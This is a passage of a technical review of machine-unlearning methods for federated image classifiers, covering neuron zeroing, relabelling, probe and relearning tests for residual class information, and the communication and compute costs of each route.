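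They also caution against relying on a single retrained model. In a separate test with CIFAR-10, three such models had between 79.1% and 80.5% accuracy on the removed client's data but often disagreed about particular images. In the 65-class task, client 1 had about 35 class-0 test images, of which 16 were still correctly classified after deletion and 18 after relabelling. With so few images, chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the differences between methods.

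A better experiment would distinguish data that only the requesting client holds from data that other clients also hold. *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (2025) uses such a design to test the removal of a whole client. Only the departing client holds images labelled 1, while the other clients share classes 2 to 9 and a tenth of the images labelled 0. The evaluation scores the model separately on the class that only the departing client held, the class that it shared with others, and the classes that only the others held. Unlearning succeeds if the model loses the first and keeps the rest. Using this design in Huang and colleagues' test would show whether a method forgets client 1's contribution or only damages class 0.

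Even so, the two retraining routes as run here very probably left traces of the deleted samples, because most of the average still comes from the original weights. But a model that had forgotten those samples completely could produce the same 97.90%.

### How far zeroing reaches

Zeroing reduced class-0 accuracy to 0% for all nine digit clients, including the eight that made no request, and for all ten clients in the 65-class task. Huang and colleagues call this over-forgetting. The term is right for a single-client request because the remaining clients still hold the class and can reasonably expect the model to recognise it.

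Zeroing looks like a reckless choice in this experiment largely because only one client asked to forget the class. The same result would be correct for a federation-wide request.

Forgetting is less complete with nine classes. The edited model still recognised 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 clients' class-0 images and 17.0% of the ImageNet clients', or about 12% overall. Random guessing among nine classes would give a similar 11%, but a retrained model would score zero. The ImageNet figure may be higher because its photographs activate somewhat different neurons from the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the edit left some of those neurons intact.

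Relabelling is less effective when the request comes from one client, because the other clients keep the correct labels and the wrong ones would need a share of nearly $(K-1)/K$ to prevail. Zeroing does not have this limit because one edit to the shared model applies to every client, and no client's updates can counteract it until training resumes.

### What the fall in global accuracy contains

Huang and colleagues take the drop in global accuracy after zeroing as a sign of damage to the remaining classes. But if the global test includes class 0, a model that forgets the class perfectly must lose accuracy too. Let $s$ be class 0's share of the test images, and let $\Delta a_0$ and $\Delta a_r$ be the changes in accuracy on class 0 and on the retained classes. The change in global accuracy is then

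$$\Delta A = s\,\Delta a_0 + (1-s)\,\Delta a_r$$

The first term is the intended loss and the second is the damage.

The standard digit test sets contain 980 zeros in MNIST, 1,744 in SVHN and 359 in USPS, together 8.1% of the 38,039 images. The original model recognised about 99% of the zeros in MNIST, 96% in SVHN and 26% in USPS, or about 89% overall. Misclassifying every zero would therefore lower global accuracy by $0.081 \times 89$, or 7.2 points. The measured drop was 6.9 points.

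For the image tasks, the per-client results give the change in class-0 accuracy, and equal class sizes give its share:

| Task | Share of class 0 | Fall in global accuracy | From class 0 | From retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8.1% | 6.9 points | 7.2 points | None |
| 9 classes | 11.1% | 17.2 points | 9.1 points | 8.1 points |
| 65 classes | 1.5% | 9.2 points | 1.1 points | 8.1 points |

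The loss of the zeros can therefore explain the whole fall in accuracy on digits. The calculation assumes that Huang and colleagues pooled the test images, but giving the three datasets equal weight only lowers the estimate from 7.2 to 7.0 points. They state that zeroing also lowered accuracy on the remaining digits, but they publish no per-class results for that task to support this. Some digits may have become worse and others better, but there is no sign of a large average loss.

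With nine classes, a little over half of the fall comes from class 0. The remaining 8.1 points correspond to an average loss of about 9 points on each retained class. With 65 classes, class 0 is too small to account for much of the fall, and nearly all of it is damage to the retained classes.

The per-class results for client 1 in the nine-class task confirm that the damage is real:

| Class | Original | Zeroing | FedCCCU |
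|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.30% | 92.35% | 94.57% |
| 2 | 90.89% | 79.86% | 89.69% |
| 3 | 88.78% | 89.28% | 90.52% |
| 4 | 91.14% | 72.73% | 87.27% |
| 5 | 95.95% | 77.62% | 95.48% |
| 6 | 95.58% | 80.59% | 93.12% |
| 7 | 97.06% | 83.33% | 95.10% |
| 8 | 96.22% | 87.56% | 95.78% |

After zeroing, the retained classes lost 11.1 points on average, slightly more than the estimate for the whole federation. Class 4 lost 18.4 points and class 5 lost 18.3, while class 3 lost none. Such uneven losses would be expected if some classes share many neurons with class 0 and others share few.

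Deletion and relabelling did not have this problem. Deletion lowered client 1's average accuracy on the retained classes by less than half a point. However, the model had no recovery training after zeroing here, so the 11.1 points measure it at its worst.

### Choosing neurons by comparing clients

Huang and colleagues propose FedCCCU as a remedy for over-forgetting. It compares the clients' lists of neurons with the highest attribution scores. For every listed neuron, the server takes the score on the requesting client, $S_{\text{forget}}$, and the highest score that any other client reports for the same class, $S_{\text{max other}}$. It computes

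$$R = \frac{S_{\text{max other}}}{S_{\text{forget}}}$$

and sets the weights of the neurons with the lowest ratios to zero. If no other client lists the neuron, $S_{\text{max other}}$ counts as zero.

A low ratio is supposed to identify a neuron that matters for class 0 on client 1 and hardly at all for class 0 elsewhere. Take three neurons:

| Neuron | Score on client 1 | Highest score elsewhere | R |
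|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | Not listed | 0 |

Plain zeroing would start with A. FedCCCU starts with C, then B, and zeroes A only if it needs a third neuron. Treating a missing score as zero is a weakness because it prioritises neurons like C, which contributes little to the class even on client 1 and may have narrowly missed the other clients' lists.

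In the nine-class task, FedCCCU lowered class-0 accuracy on client 1 from 94.33% to 16.55%. Average accuracy on the retained classes fell by only 1.3 points, far less than with plain zeroing. Huang and colleagues' own class-0 figures contradict their claim that FedCCCU largely spares the clients that made no request. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27.78% on client 2 and from 94.05% to 20.54% on client 3.

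Class 4 survived and the other clients' class 0 did not, which is the reverse of what the ratio should produce. The ratio compares clients' scores for class 0 only, so it should protect other clients' class 0, but it doesn't measure whether a neuron also serves class 4. FedCCCU may have removed fewer neurons than plain zeroing, or less influential ones. Alternatively, neurons with low ratios may happen to be more specific to class 0. Comparing the two methods with the same number of neurons zeroed, at several such numbers, would help to decide between these explanations.

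The other clients' loss has a simpler cause. Clients 1 to 5 all take their class 0 images from CIFAR-10, so a neuron that detects an airplane's wing would get nearly the same average score on each of these clients. The highest of nine other scores will often exceed client 1's, so $R$ will be near or above 1 for most important neurons, and the ranking among them will depend largely on chance.

No choice of neurons could make the shared model forget class 0 for one client alone if both clients' images of that class have the same distribution. The model receives only the image, with no indication of which client it belongs to, so its expected accuracy on new images must be the same for both. Client 1's accuracy of 16.55% is about 73 correct images out of 441, and client 3's 20.54% is about 38 out of 185. Chance could easily produce that difference. Client 2's 27.78% is five images out of 18.

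FedCCCU could work where client 1's images look different from the other clients' images. The ImageNet clients would have been the natural place to check this, since their photographs differ from client 1's in resolution and detail. But Huang and colleagues report FedCCCU's per-class results for only three clients, and in the nine-class setting all three hold CIFAR-10 images.

The 65-class results are harder to interpret. Class-0 accuracy stayed at 50.00% for one client and at 53.85% for another, and fell from 76.74% to 55.81% for a third. They are labelled clients 1 to 3, but their class-0 results under the original model and the other three methods are identical to those of clients 3 to 5 in the earlier per-client table. If the earlier numbering is correct, the row for the client that made the request is missing, so readers can't tell whether FedCCCU forgot anything for that client. The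 two unchanged scores would then be the desired result, since those clients made no request, but they are based on about two images and 13 images.

### Entries without an explanation

In the digit task, the original model recognised only 26% to 29% of the USPS clients' zeros, although its global accuracy was 94%. Strangely, that share rose to between 52% and 54% when client 1 deleted its MNIST zeros, and to between 89% and 91% when it relabelled them instead.

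Relabelling trains the model to stop classifying handwritten zeros as zeros. USPS zeros are handwritten too, so it should make them harder to recognise. USPS supplies only about 5% of the training images, which could explain why the original score was poor, but not why it recovered after training on wrong MNIST labels. Huang and colleagues don't explain the recovery, which may be due to a quirk of the original model or an error in the table.

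The paper suggests that some smaller improvements in the 65-class task occurred because unlearning can act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For example, accuracy rose from 60% to 73.33% on one client and from 33.33% to 66.67% on another. These percentages fit a rise from nine to eleven correct images out of 15, and from one to two out of three. The 26-point loss that the paper highlights in the nine-class task also amounts to only six images out of 23.

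Global accuracy rose after deletion, by 1.6 points on digits and 3.5 points with 65 classes. This may be because the original models had not finished training, so further rounds improved them even with only one client taking part. If so, some of the differences between the original and edited models reflect extra training. The tables give single values with no range over repeated runs.

The paper is also inconsistent in several details. Client 1's original accuracy on zeros is 98.95% in one table and 98.77% in another. Client numbering in the text starts from 0 in some places and from 1 in others, so "client5" and "client8" in the text are clients 6 and 9 in the tables, but "client9" is also client 9. The text says zeroing lowers class-0 accuracy with 65 classes from 60.31% to 0%, but the correct starting value is 62.86%, and 60.31% is the global accuracy after zeroing. Huang and colleagues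 posted the paper on 8 October 2025 and had not published a corrected version as of January 2026.

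## What remains of the class inside the model

In Huang and colleagues' digit test, zeroing neurons lowered class-0 accuracy to 0% for all nine clients. Accuracy measures only the labels the model outputs. The earlier layers may still separate zeros from other digits. If they do, anyone with the model's weights may be able to restore the class with little effort.

### How a model can stop naming a class it still represents

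The final layer computes each class's score, $z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$, from the features $h$ that the lower layers extract from an image. Changing $w_c$ alone can stop the model from predicting $c$.

Suppose a network represents a picture of a car by the features (4, 1) and a picture of a truck by (1, 4). With the weights (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "truck", the car scores 4 for "car" and 1 for "truck". If unlearning changes the "car" weights to (−1, 0), the car scores −4 for "car" and 1 for "truck", so the model labels it a truck. It still labels the truck correctly. Forget accuracy has fallen to zero and retain accuracy is intact, but both pictures have the same features as before, so restoring the old weights makes the model label the car correctly again.

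Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show why training can lead to this result. In a network trained for long enough, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean $\mu_c$, and the weights $w_c$ point in the same direction as that mean. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. Gao and colleagues assumed such a network, held its features fixed, and worked out where gradient ascent on class $c$ would take the final layer. The new weights are

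$$w_c = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_c, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

so they point directly away from the class, as in the example. A similar argument, they write, applies to random labels.

Real unlearning usually updates every layer, so a further experiment tested how much the lower layers contribute. On CIFAR-10, relabelling that could change only the final layer gave a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 93.39%. With all layers free to change, the figures were 0% and 92.93%. Changing the lower layers was therefore unnecessary for success on the usual measures. Even when they could change, forget accuracy dropped to almost zero within the first few training steps, while the class remained about as easy to identify from the features throughout the run. Once the final layer stops predicting the class, there is little error left to change the lower layers.

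*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that a model can match the retrained model's outputs exactly and still retain information about the forgotten class. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer, and a ten-class final layer combines them into ten scores. At least 502 independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on the scores. Two models can give identical outputs even if, in one of them, the features of every forgotten image are shifted along such a direction.

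### Four ways to look for the class

A linear probe tests whether the features still separate the class:

1. The tester freezes every layer except the last.
2. A new final layer with fresh weights replaces the old one.
3. The tester trains this layer on images of all classes, including the forgotten one, with their correct labels.
4. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten class is the result.

The new layer can only weight and add existing features, so a high score means those features already distinguish the class. But the test needs many labelled images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the probe trained on all 5,000 images of the forgotten class.

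Ha and colleagues devised a test that needs only a handful, called prototype relearning. It averages the features of a few images of the class to get a prototype $p$, and then checks whether new images lie close to it. The squared distance from an image's features to the prototype is

$$\lVert h-p\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2p\cdot h + \lVert p\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so a short distance corresponds to a high value of $2p\cdot h - \lVert p\rVert^2$. This has the same form as a final-layer score with weights $2p$ and bias $-\lVert p\rVert^2$. The tester blends these weights and this bias with the unlearned model's own values for the class, choosing a blend that lowers accuracy on the retained classes by no more than one percentage point. In ResNet-18, the edit changes 513 of about 11 million parameters without any training. A single image can be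 enough to restore the class this way. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few images mostly failed to do so in Ha and colleagues' tests.

A third test retrains the final layer without any images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, draw random feature vectors and classify them with the unlearned model's final layer. For each retained class, they keep the vectors classified with the highest confidence as examples of that class. They relabel those with the lowest confidence as the forgotten class, because these lie near the boundaries between classes. They then train the final layer on both groups and measure accuracy on real images.

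The fourth measure is relearning speed. The tester trains the model further on a few images of the forgotten class and counts the epochs, or passes through those images, until accuracy on new images of the class reaches a threshold. The tester also needs to check retain accuracy, because a model trained on a single class can reach any threshold by giving every image that label.

### The three routes on one scale

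*Erased, but Not Gone* applies the probe and the relearning test to models representing all three routes. The experiment removed the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained centrally on CIFAR-10. The relearning test trained each model on five airplane pictures, with a threshold of 90% accuracy on new ones.

The relabelling method is Amnesiac, from 2021. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) describes it as random relabelling. *Erased, but Not Gone* runs it with five epochs of ordinary training, which fits that description.

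The closest relative of neuron zeroing in the comparison is selective synaptic dampening (SSD), a method from 2024. SSD scores the importance of each weight by its average squared gradient, once on the forgotten images ($I_i^f$) and once on all the data ($I_i$). It changes a weight only if $I_i^f > \alpha I_i$, and then multiplies it by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_i}{I_i^f},\ 1\right)$$

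With the settings used here, $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, SSD shrinks every selected weight to less than a tenth of its size. For example, a weight of 0.5 that is 20 times as important to airplanes as to the data overall becomes 0.025. This is close to zeroing, but unlike the zeroing methods of Wang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, SSD selects individual weights instead of whole channels or neurons and has no recovery training.

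| Model | Forget accuracy | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes | Relearned to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.11% | – |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 45.14% | 98.26% | 7 of 10 models, in 44–48 epochs |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 74.68% | 97.45% | 0 of 3 runs |
| SSD | 0.00% | 70.24% | 97.37% | 3 of 3 runs, in 25–35 epochs |

The three unlearned models have the same forget accuracy but different probe results. Retraining lowered the probe's accuracy on airplanes by 53 points, SSD (dampening) by 28 and Amnesiac (relabelling) by 24. By this measure, SSD and Amnesiac removed only about half as much of the class as retraining did.

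The four-point gap between Amnesiac and SSD is too small to rank them, especially as the probe results have no range over repeated runs, and the relearning test reverses their order. SSD relearned airplanes faster than any retrained model and still had a retain accuracy of 79% to 83% when it reached the threshold, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained models. Amnesiac never reached the threshold, although the probe identified airplanes from its features slightly better. Perhaps five images are enough to reactivate the detector that SSD weakened, but not to reverse Amnesiac's training, which pushed the class towards nine other labels.

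Amnesiac changed the features considerably, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On airplanes, retrained models typically scored about 0.8 against each other. SSD scored 0.603 against them, barely above the original model's 0.580, and Amnesiac scored 0.087. Amnesiac's relabelling rearranged the airplanes' features into a pattern unlike that in the original or retrained models, but a linear layer could still pick out three quarters of the airplanes.

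The probe identified 49% of the forgotten images after Boundary Shrink, the method that uses nearest labels. That is only four points above the retrained model, so it does not indicate a large remnant of the class. Boundary Shrink's main weakness in this test was damage to the other classes, on which the probe's accuracy fell to 85%.

### Why a retrained model still separates the lost class

A probe that identifies 45% of the airplanes using a model retrained without airplanes performs far above the 10% expected by chance. Gao and colleagues obtained 77.35% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten choices of forgotten class.

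The two studies used the same network and dataset, so much of the difference probably comes from how they trained the models and the probes. *Erased, but Not Gone* trained its probe for ten epochs at a low learning rate, which is enough for the retained classes, whose features form tight clusters, but may be too little for a class whose features the network never learned to cluster. Its models also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, while Gao and colleagues started from random ones. CIFAR-100 has no airplane class, so the retrained models were still not trained on the deleted images. A single probe score is hard to interpret without the retrained model's score under the same settings.

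The class is readable because features learned for other classes can distinguish it too. Imagine three features that detect wheels, a cargo bed and wings:

| Picture | Wheels | Cargo bed | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network can learn to detect wheels, cargo beds and wings from trucks and airplanes alone. A probe can then use these features to distinguish cars from both classes, even though the network never trained on a car. The probe subtracts the cargo-bed and wing values from the wheel value, which gives cars a score of 1 and trucks and airplanes a score of 0.

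Cai and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing retrained ResNet-18 models, which had never seen the forgotten classes, with a randomly initialised network. On CIFAR-100, a probe recognised 75.50% of the forgotten classes' images from the retrained models' features, but only 4.61% from the random network's. Training on the other classes therefore supplied almost all of the separation. The probe also recognised more of these images when the retrained model was more accurate. Retraining removed more in image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. With five forgotten classes, the probe's overlap with the correct regions fell from 67.56% to 42.26%.

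For a single forgotten class in CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues' probe even scored higher on the retrained models (85.20%) than on the originals (75.00%). A likely reason is that the retrained network had never fitted the forgotten images, so the probe learned the class from features much like those of new images. The retained classes' training images, by contrast, had unusually tidy features that new images do not match.

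Retraining is exact unlearning whatever a probe finds, so these results do not show that it left traces of the deleted data. Cai and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of data from knowledge deletion, which requires that nobody can train a classifier to recognise the class from the model's features. Their example is a service that supplies face features to other companies. If the service deletes a person's photos and retrains, a customer with its own photos of that person can still build a classifier that recognises them. The retrained model therefore fails the test for knowledge deletion and is the wrong standard for it.

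### Relearning in a federation

Chen and Shu's benchmark provides the only federated result among these tests. Chen and Shu took models from which a class had been removed across 20 clients and trained them again on the deleted samples. They measured durability as

$$R_k = A\big(M_u^{(k)}, D_F\big)$$

which is the accuracy $A$ on the forgotten samples after $k$ epochs of training on those same samples. A durable method should keep $R_k$ close to the value for the retrained model. Three epochs restored the class in every case, including after full retraining. Patterns that the researchers had planted in the training data, by contrast, did not return.

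Chen and Shu explain that removal resets the final layer but leaves the underlying features intact. This could be true of edited models, but not of a model retrained from scratch, which never learned features from the class. Features learned from the other classes are a better explanation. They would also account for the contrast with the planted patterns, since learning the other classes does not require detecting an artificial mark.

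However, $R_k$ is weak evidence about features because it uses no retained images. A model that learned to give every image the restored label would score 100%. This happened to SCRUB, which trains a model to depart from its original outputs on the forgotten images, in *Erased, but Not Gone*. It relearned airplanes in four or five epochs, but its retain accuracy was then 0%. Three epochs on a single class could have the same effect in a federated model. The $R_k$ result still shows that retraining provides no lasting barrier against someone who has the class's data and trains on it.

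### What remains beyond the retrained level

Retrained models also reveal the class, so the useful figure is the difference between an unlearned model and one retrained without that class. Dehghani and colleagues build this comparison into their method. The table shows the comparison for random relabelling, and the first row uses Amnesiac as the relabelling method. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, and the other figures are accuracies on the forgotten class.

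| Test | Dataset | Retrained | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, *Erased, but Not Gone* | CIFAR-10 | 45.14% | 74.68% | +29.5 |
| Probe, Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 77.35% | 92.49% | +15.1 |
| Probe, Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 85.20% | 79.00% | −6.2 |
| Prototype from five images | CIFAR-10 | 10.51% | 41.54% | +31.0 |
| Prototype from five images | CIFAR-100 | 39.60% | 58.20% | +18.6 |
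| No images | CIFAR-10 | 32.72% | 71.57% | +38.9 |
| No images | CIFAR-100 | 46.70% | 81.90% | +35.2 |

The prototype and image-free results come from Dehghani and colleagues. Their relabelled models still recognised 12.84% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10 before any relearning, but relabelling would still score clearly higher than retraining without that initial accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, every test detects more information about the class after relabelling than after retraining. On CIFAR-100, where the 99 other classes supply enough features to separate almost anything, the probe detects no more after relabelling than after retraining. The prototype test still detects more, probably because it is more demanding. It works only if the class's images lie close together, whereas a probe can separate a scattered class if it has enough examples. Random relabelling seems to leave the images closer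 together than retraining does.

DELETE was among the best relabelling methods on ordinary accuracy but does badly on restoration tests. Five images restored accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 75.94%, and the image-free test restored it to 95.19%. DELETE trains each forgotten image towards the classes the original model ranked next most likely. These are similar for most images of a class, so the images probably stay clustered, whereas random labels train them towards different classes. DELETE's soft labels protect the retained classes, but they may also preserve the cluster that makes the forgotten class easy to restore.

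The image-free test calls for more caution because it assigns the regions where the model is least confident to the forgotten class, and training with random labels makes the model uncertain about that class's images. Some of the 71.57% may reflect this uncertainty instead of surviving knowledge. Continued training on the retained classes, which never uses the forgotten images, scored 31.98%, about the same as retraining. Dehghani and colleagues state that recovery does not prove that a model has memorised its training data.

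### Whether the choice of weights matters

If the final layer accounts for most of the forgetting, choosing more carefully which weights to update should make little difference to what remains of the class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* tests this directly by training a ResNet-18 on random labels for the forgotten class and correct labels for the rest, varying only which weights could change. One version used SalUn's gradient-based mask, another used a random mask of the same size, and a third used no mask.

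Prototypes built from five images recovered the class equally well in all three. On CIFAR-10, recovery was about 52 points higher than in the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, it was close to the retrained model's recovery, which was already high.

The proposed explanation is that, even before masking, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images lies in the last layers, so any sufficiently large mask leaves most of the change there. SalUn's masks were also hardly specific to the class, since masks for different classes overlapped heavily. Selecting weights by average squared gradient, the kind of importance score that SSD uses, gave nearly the same mask as SalUn. SSD may still select different weights, because it compares the forgotten images with all the data.

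A further version froze the last block and the final layer, so that only earlier layers could change. The model still stopped naming the class, but a linear probe could still separate it, so the class remained in the features. Neuron zeroing may have the same problem because it also relies on finding the right weights, though this experiment retrained the selected weights rather than deleting them. None of these studies ran the same probe on a model after channel pruning and full recovery training. Recovery training alone would probably erase little, since continued training on the retained classes lowered Gao and colleagues' probe score only from 94.02% to 89.71%.

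### Methods that target the features

Some methods are designed to remove the class from the features directly. Spotter, by Ha and colleagues, combines its soft labels with a loss term that pushes the features of forgotten images apart, so that their average no longer represents the class.

Gao and colleagues instead tie each class's final-layer weights to the mean of its features, so the final layer cannot change independently of them. This makes forgetting much harder. With random labels on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy stayed at 80.70%, and the probe still scored 85.71%. The retrained model scored 77.35% on the probe, so their claim that such methods consistently reveal less than retraining does not hold here. The approach worked better with UNSIR, a method that damages the class with artificial noise and then repairs the rest. The probe's score fell to 31.16%, and retain accuracy was about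 two points lower than the original model's, although the model still recognised 12.91% of the forgotten images.

Cai and colleagues' method, ERASE, leaves the network unchanged and edits the features it releases. It moves the features of each forgotten image to where those of a retained class would lie. A new probe then recognised 0% of the images of a single forgotten class in CIFAR-100. This protects a company that keeps its model private and releases only features, but it would not protect a federation, where every client receives the weights and can compute the unedited features itself.

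### What carries over to federated learning

Apart from Chen and Shu's benchmark, all these experiments used centrally trained models. The mechanism should carry over to federated models, because averaging produces an ordinary network with the same kind of final layer. If every client that holds the class relabels it, their updates all make the final layer less likely to predict that class, and so does the average. The exact percentages are less likely to hold. Clients with strong label skew often train a less accurate model, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would reveal less about a missing class.

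Access to the model is a greater concern in a federation than in most central systems, because a federated server sends the whole model to its clients, while a company can keep its model private. A probe needs only the model's features, which some companies release, but prototype relearning and the image-free test also use the weights of the final layer. Prototype relearning needs only a few images of the class, which a client that once held the class may still have.

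After a single-client request, these tests should still detect the class, because the other clients continue to train on it. A high probe score therefore does not show whether the requesting client's samples left a trace, which is what membership inference tests for.

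## What each route costs and who bears it

Huang and colleagues report no running times or traffic for their test of the three routes. Any comparison of these must therefore rely on arithmetic and on studies that timed one or two of the routes.

### One account for all three routes

In each round, every participating client downloads the model and sends back a changed copy. For $R$ rounds with $m$ clients each and a model of $B$ bytes, the traffic is

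$$R \times m \times 2 \times B$$

Local computation grows with the number of image passes, where one pass is training once on one image. If each client holds $n$ images and trains on them $E$ times per round, the total is $R \times m \times E \times n$. Waiting time depends on the slowest client in each round, because the server can't average until the last update arrives. The remaining item is stored history, which is anything the server must keep from the original training in case somebody later asks for a removal.

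Take a federation with the following assumptions:

- 100 clients hold 500 images each, 50 from each of ten classes, and the server normally picks 25 clients per round.
- The model is a ResNet-18, whose 11 million weights take up 44 MB.
- Clients go through their images five times per round.
- Training from scratch takes 200 rounds.
- Relabelling takes ten rounds with every client that has to relabel. These clients mix in their retained images, so no recovery follows.
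- Zeroing takes a scoring pass by 25 clients and 20 recovery rounds.
- A client normally finishes a round in one minute but has a 5% chance of needing ten.

One ordinary round then moves 25 × 2 × 44 MB, or 2.2 GB.

| Request and route | Traffic | Image passes | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation-wide, delete-retrain | 440 GB | 11.3 million | 25 hours |
| Federation-wide, relabelling | 88 GB | 2.5 million | 1.7 hours |
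| Federation-wide, zeroing | 45 GB | 1.1 million | 2.5 hours |
| Single client, delete-retrain by all | 440 GB | 12.5 million | 25 hours |
| Single client, relabelling by that client | 0.9 GB | 25,000 | 15 minutes |
| Single client, zeroing | 45 GB | 1.3 million | 2.5 hours |

Exact retraining takes about the same amount of computation for both requests. It takes slightly more for the single-client request, which removes 50 images, than for the federation-wide request, which removes 5,000, because more images remain to train on.

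For the federation-wide request, relabelling sends twice as much data as zeroing but finishes sooner because it needs half as many rounds. Its rounds take longer on average (9.9 minutes against 7.5) because each involves 100 clients rather than 25. A round with 100 clients almost always includes at least one slow client, while a round with 25 does so 72% of the time.

The traffic for relabelling also grows with the number of clients that hold the class, at 0.88 GB per holder. With fewer than about 51 holders, relabelling would need less traffic than zeroing. All or nearly all of the holders have to cooperate. About ten of the 100 holders could refuse, according to the idealised calculation for ten classes.

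A single client that relabels its data needs only 0.9 GB, but averaging keeps only about a hundredth of its change to the model. About 90 clients that hold the class would have to relabel to make the model forget it, which would in effect be a federation-wide removal that nobody requested.

### The scoring pass and the stored history

Recovery accounts for nearly all the data transferred in zeroing. The 25 scoring clients download 1.1 GB in total. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 channels, so each client's average activations for ten classes come to 48,000 numbers, or 0.2 MB. Each recovery round adds 2.2 GB. Five rounds, as in Chen and Shu's benchmark, would bring the total to 12 GB. The 113 rounds that Wang and colleagues needed on evenly spread data would bring it to 250 GB, more than half the amount transferred in retraining.

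Other scores require more communication or computation than average activation. FedMemPrune needs a gradient from every remaining client, and each gradient is as large as the model, so its scoring pass would transfer 8.8 GB here. Gradient attribution transfers little data but can require a lot of computation. With 20 steps per channel and 50 images, scoring 4,800 channels one at a time takes 4.8 million gradient calculations on each client. That is about 40 times the client's share of retraining from scratch, although many of these calculations involve only the later layers. Varying all the activations in a layer together would reduce the number to about 20,000 but give a slightly different score.

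None of the three routes needs stored history, but some shortcuts to retraining do. FedEraser would require the server to store 44 GB if it kept every participating client's update from every fifth round. Sharding with 20 shards and ten saved copies of each model would take 8.8 GB. The server has to store this data even if nobody ever requests a removal.

### Measured speed-ups for pruning

In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, TF-IDF pruning was 8.9 to 11.0 times faster than retraining for ResNets and 7.9 to 9.1 times faster for VGG networks. On CIFAR-100 the speed-ups were 9.9 and 8.4 times. Removing two classes at once from ResNet-20 gave speed-ups of 8.7 to 10.6 times. These figures compare rounds of recovery with rounds of retraining, so they exclude the scoring pass, but with TF-IDF this omission makes little difference.

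The speed-ups come from FedSGD, a variant in which each client computes one gradient per round instead of training for several passes. For label skew, Wang and colleagues report only round counts, which they measured using FedAvg with five local passes. Multiplying these counts by the speed-ups would therefore not give the number of rounds that retraining takes. The table compares pruning with the second-order method that adds noise to the weights:

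| Label skew | Pruning, CIFAR-10 | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Pruning, CIFAR-100 | Noise, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 rounds | 610 | 110 | 700 |
| Moderate | 135 | 750 | 163 | 820 |
| One class per group of clients | 181 | 1,110 | 235 | 1,190 |

Strong skew lengthened recovery by 60% on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on CIFAR-100. The noise-based method took five to six times as many rounds as pruning.

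Even a long recovery can require little data transfer if the model is small. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or 1.1 MB, and each round involved 25 clients, so 113 rounds transfer roughly 6 GB and 181 rounds transfer 10 GB. Removing the pruned channels from the file, instead of sending them as zeros, would save about another tenth. Most weights connect one channel to another, so cutting 5% of the channels leaves about $0.95^2$, or 90%, of the weights.

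### Speed-ups that leave out recovery

Chen and Shu timed the removal of one client from four medical datasets. Most approximate methods ran about 15 to 107 times faster than full retraining. FedEraser ran at 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining and was slower on three of the four datasets. They did not time pruning or random relabelling.

These figures cover only the unlearning step and omit the five recovery rounds that followed it. Training from scratch took 150 rounds. If a recovery round takes as long as a training round, a method with a speed-up of $s$ has an overall speed-up of

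$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{5}{150}}$$

If a method needs five recovery rounds, a 25-fold speedup before recovery falls to about 14-fold, and a 100-fold speedup falls to 23-fold. No method with five recovery rounds can be more than 30 times faster. Pruning would probably come close to that limit in this benchmark because its scoring pass takes little compute, but the limit depends on how many recovery rounds are needed.

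Wei and colleagues include recovery in their timings and report a smaller gain. When they removed one of ten clients, FedMemPrune reached its best test accuracy in about half the time retraining needed. Recovery took 40 rounds on CIFAR-100, 30 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On CIFAR-10, the time advantage largely disappeared when they reset 60% or more of the weights. It also shrank when most clients left at once, since little of the old model was worth keeping. They reset only 20% of the weights to remove a class, so recovery should take no longer than it does after removing a client.

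They also describe FedAU, a 2024 method that uses random labels and retrains only the final layer, which takes very little computation. They give no running time, but their accuracy figures suggest it saves time by forgetting less. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, FedAU still recognised 77.9% of the samples that had depended most on the removed client, against 12.8% for the retrained model. Its test accuracy was also 12 points lower.

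### Time, traffic and energy on real devices

The most detailed measurements come from *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026), which used a different kind of federation. Ding, Huang and Wang connected three Jetson boards, small computers for running AI on devices, over Wi-Fi. One acted as the server and held a large language model, and the other two held smaller ones. The models learned from each other's outputs (mutual distillation). The "class" to be removed was a group of ten fictitious authors whose data was held by different clients.

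Their method, HERD, records which model learned from which and corrects only those most likely to pass the removed knowledge on. The table also includes PURGE, a method that divides the data into shards before training:

| Request | Retraining | HERD | PURGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 5,422 s, 1,684 MB | 122 s, 9.9 MB | 576 s, 59 MB |
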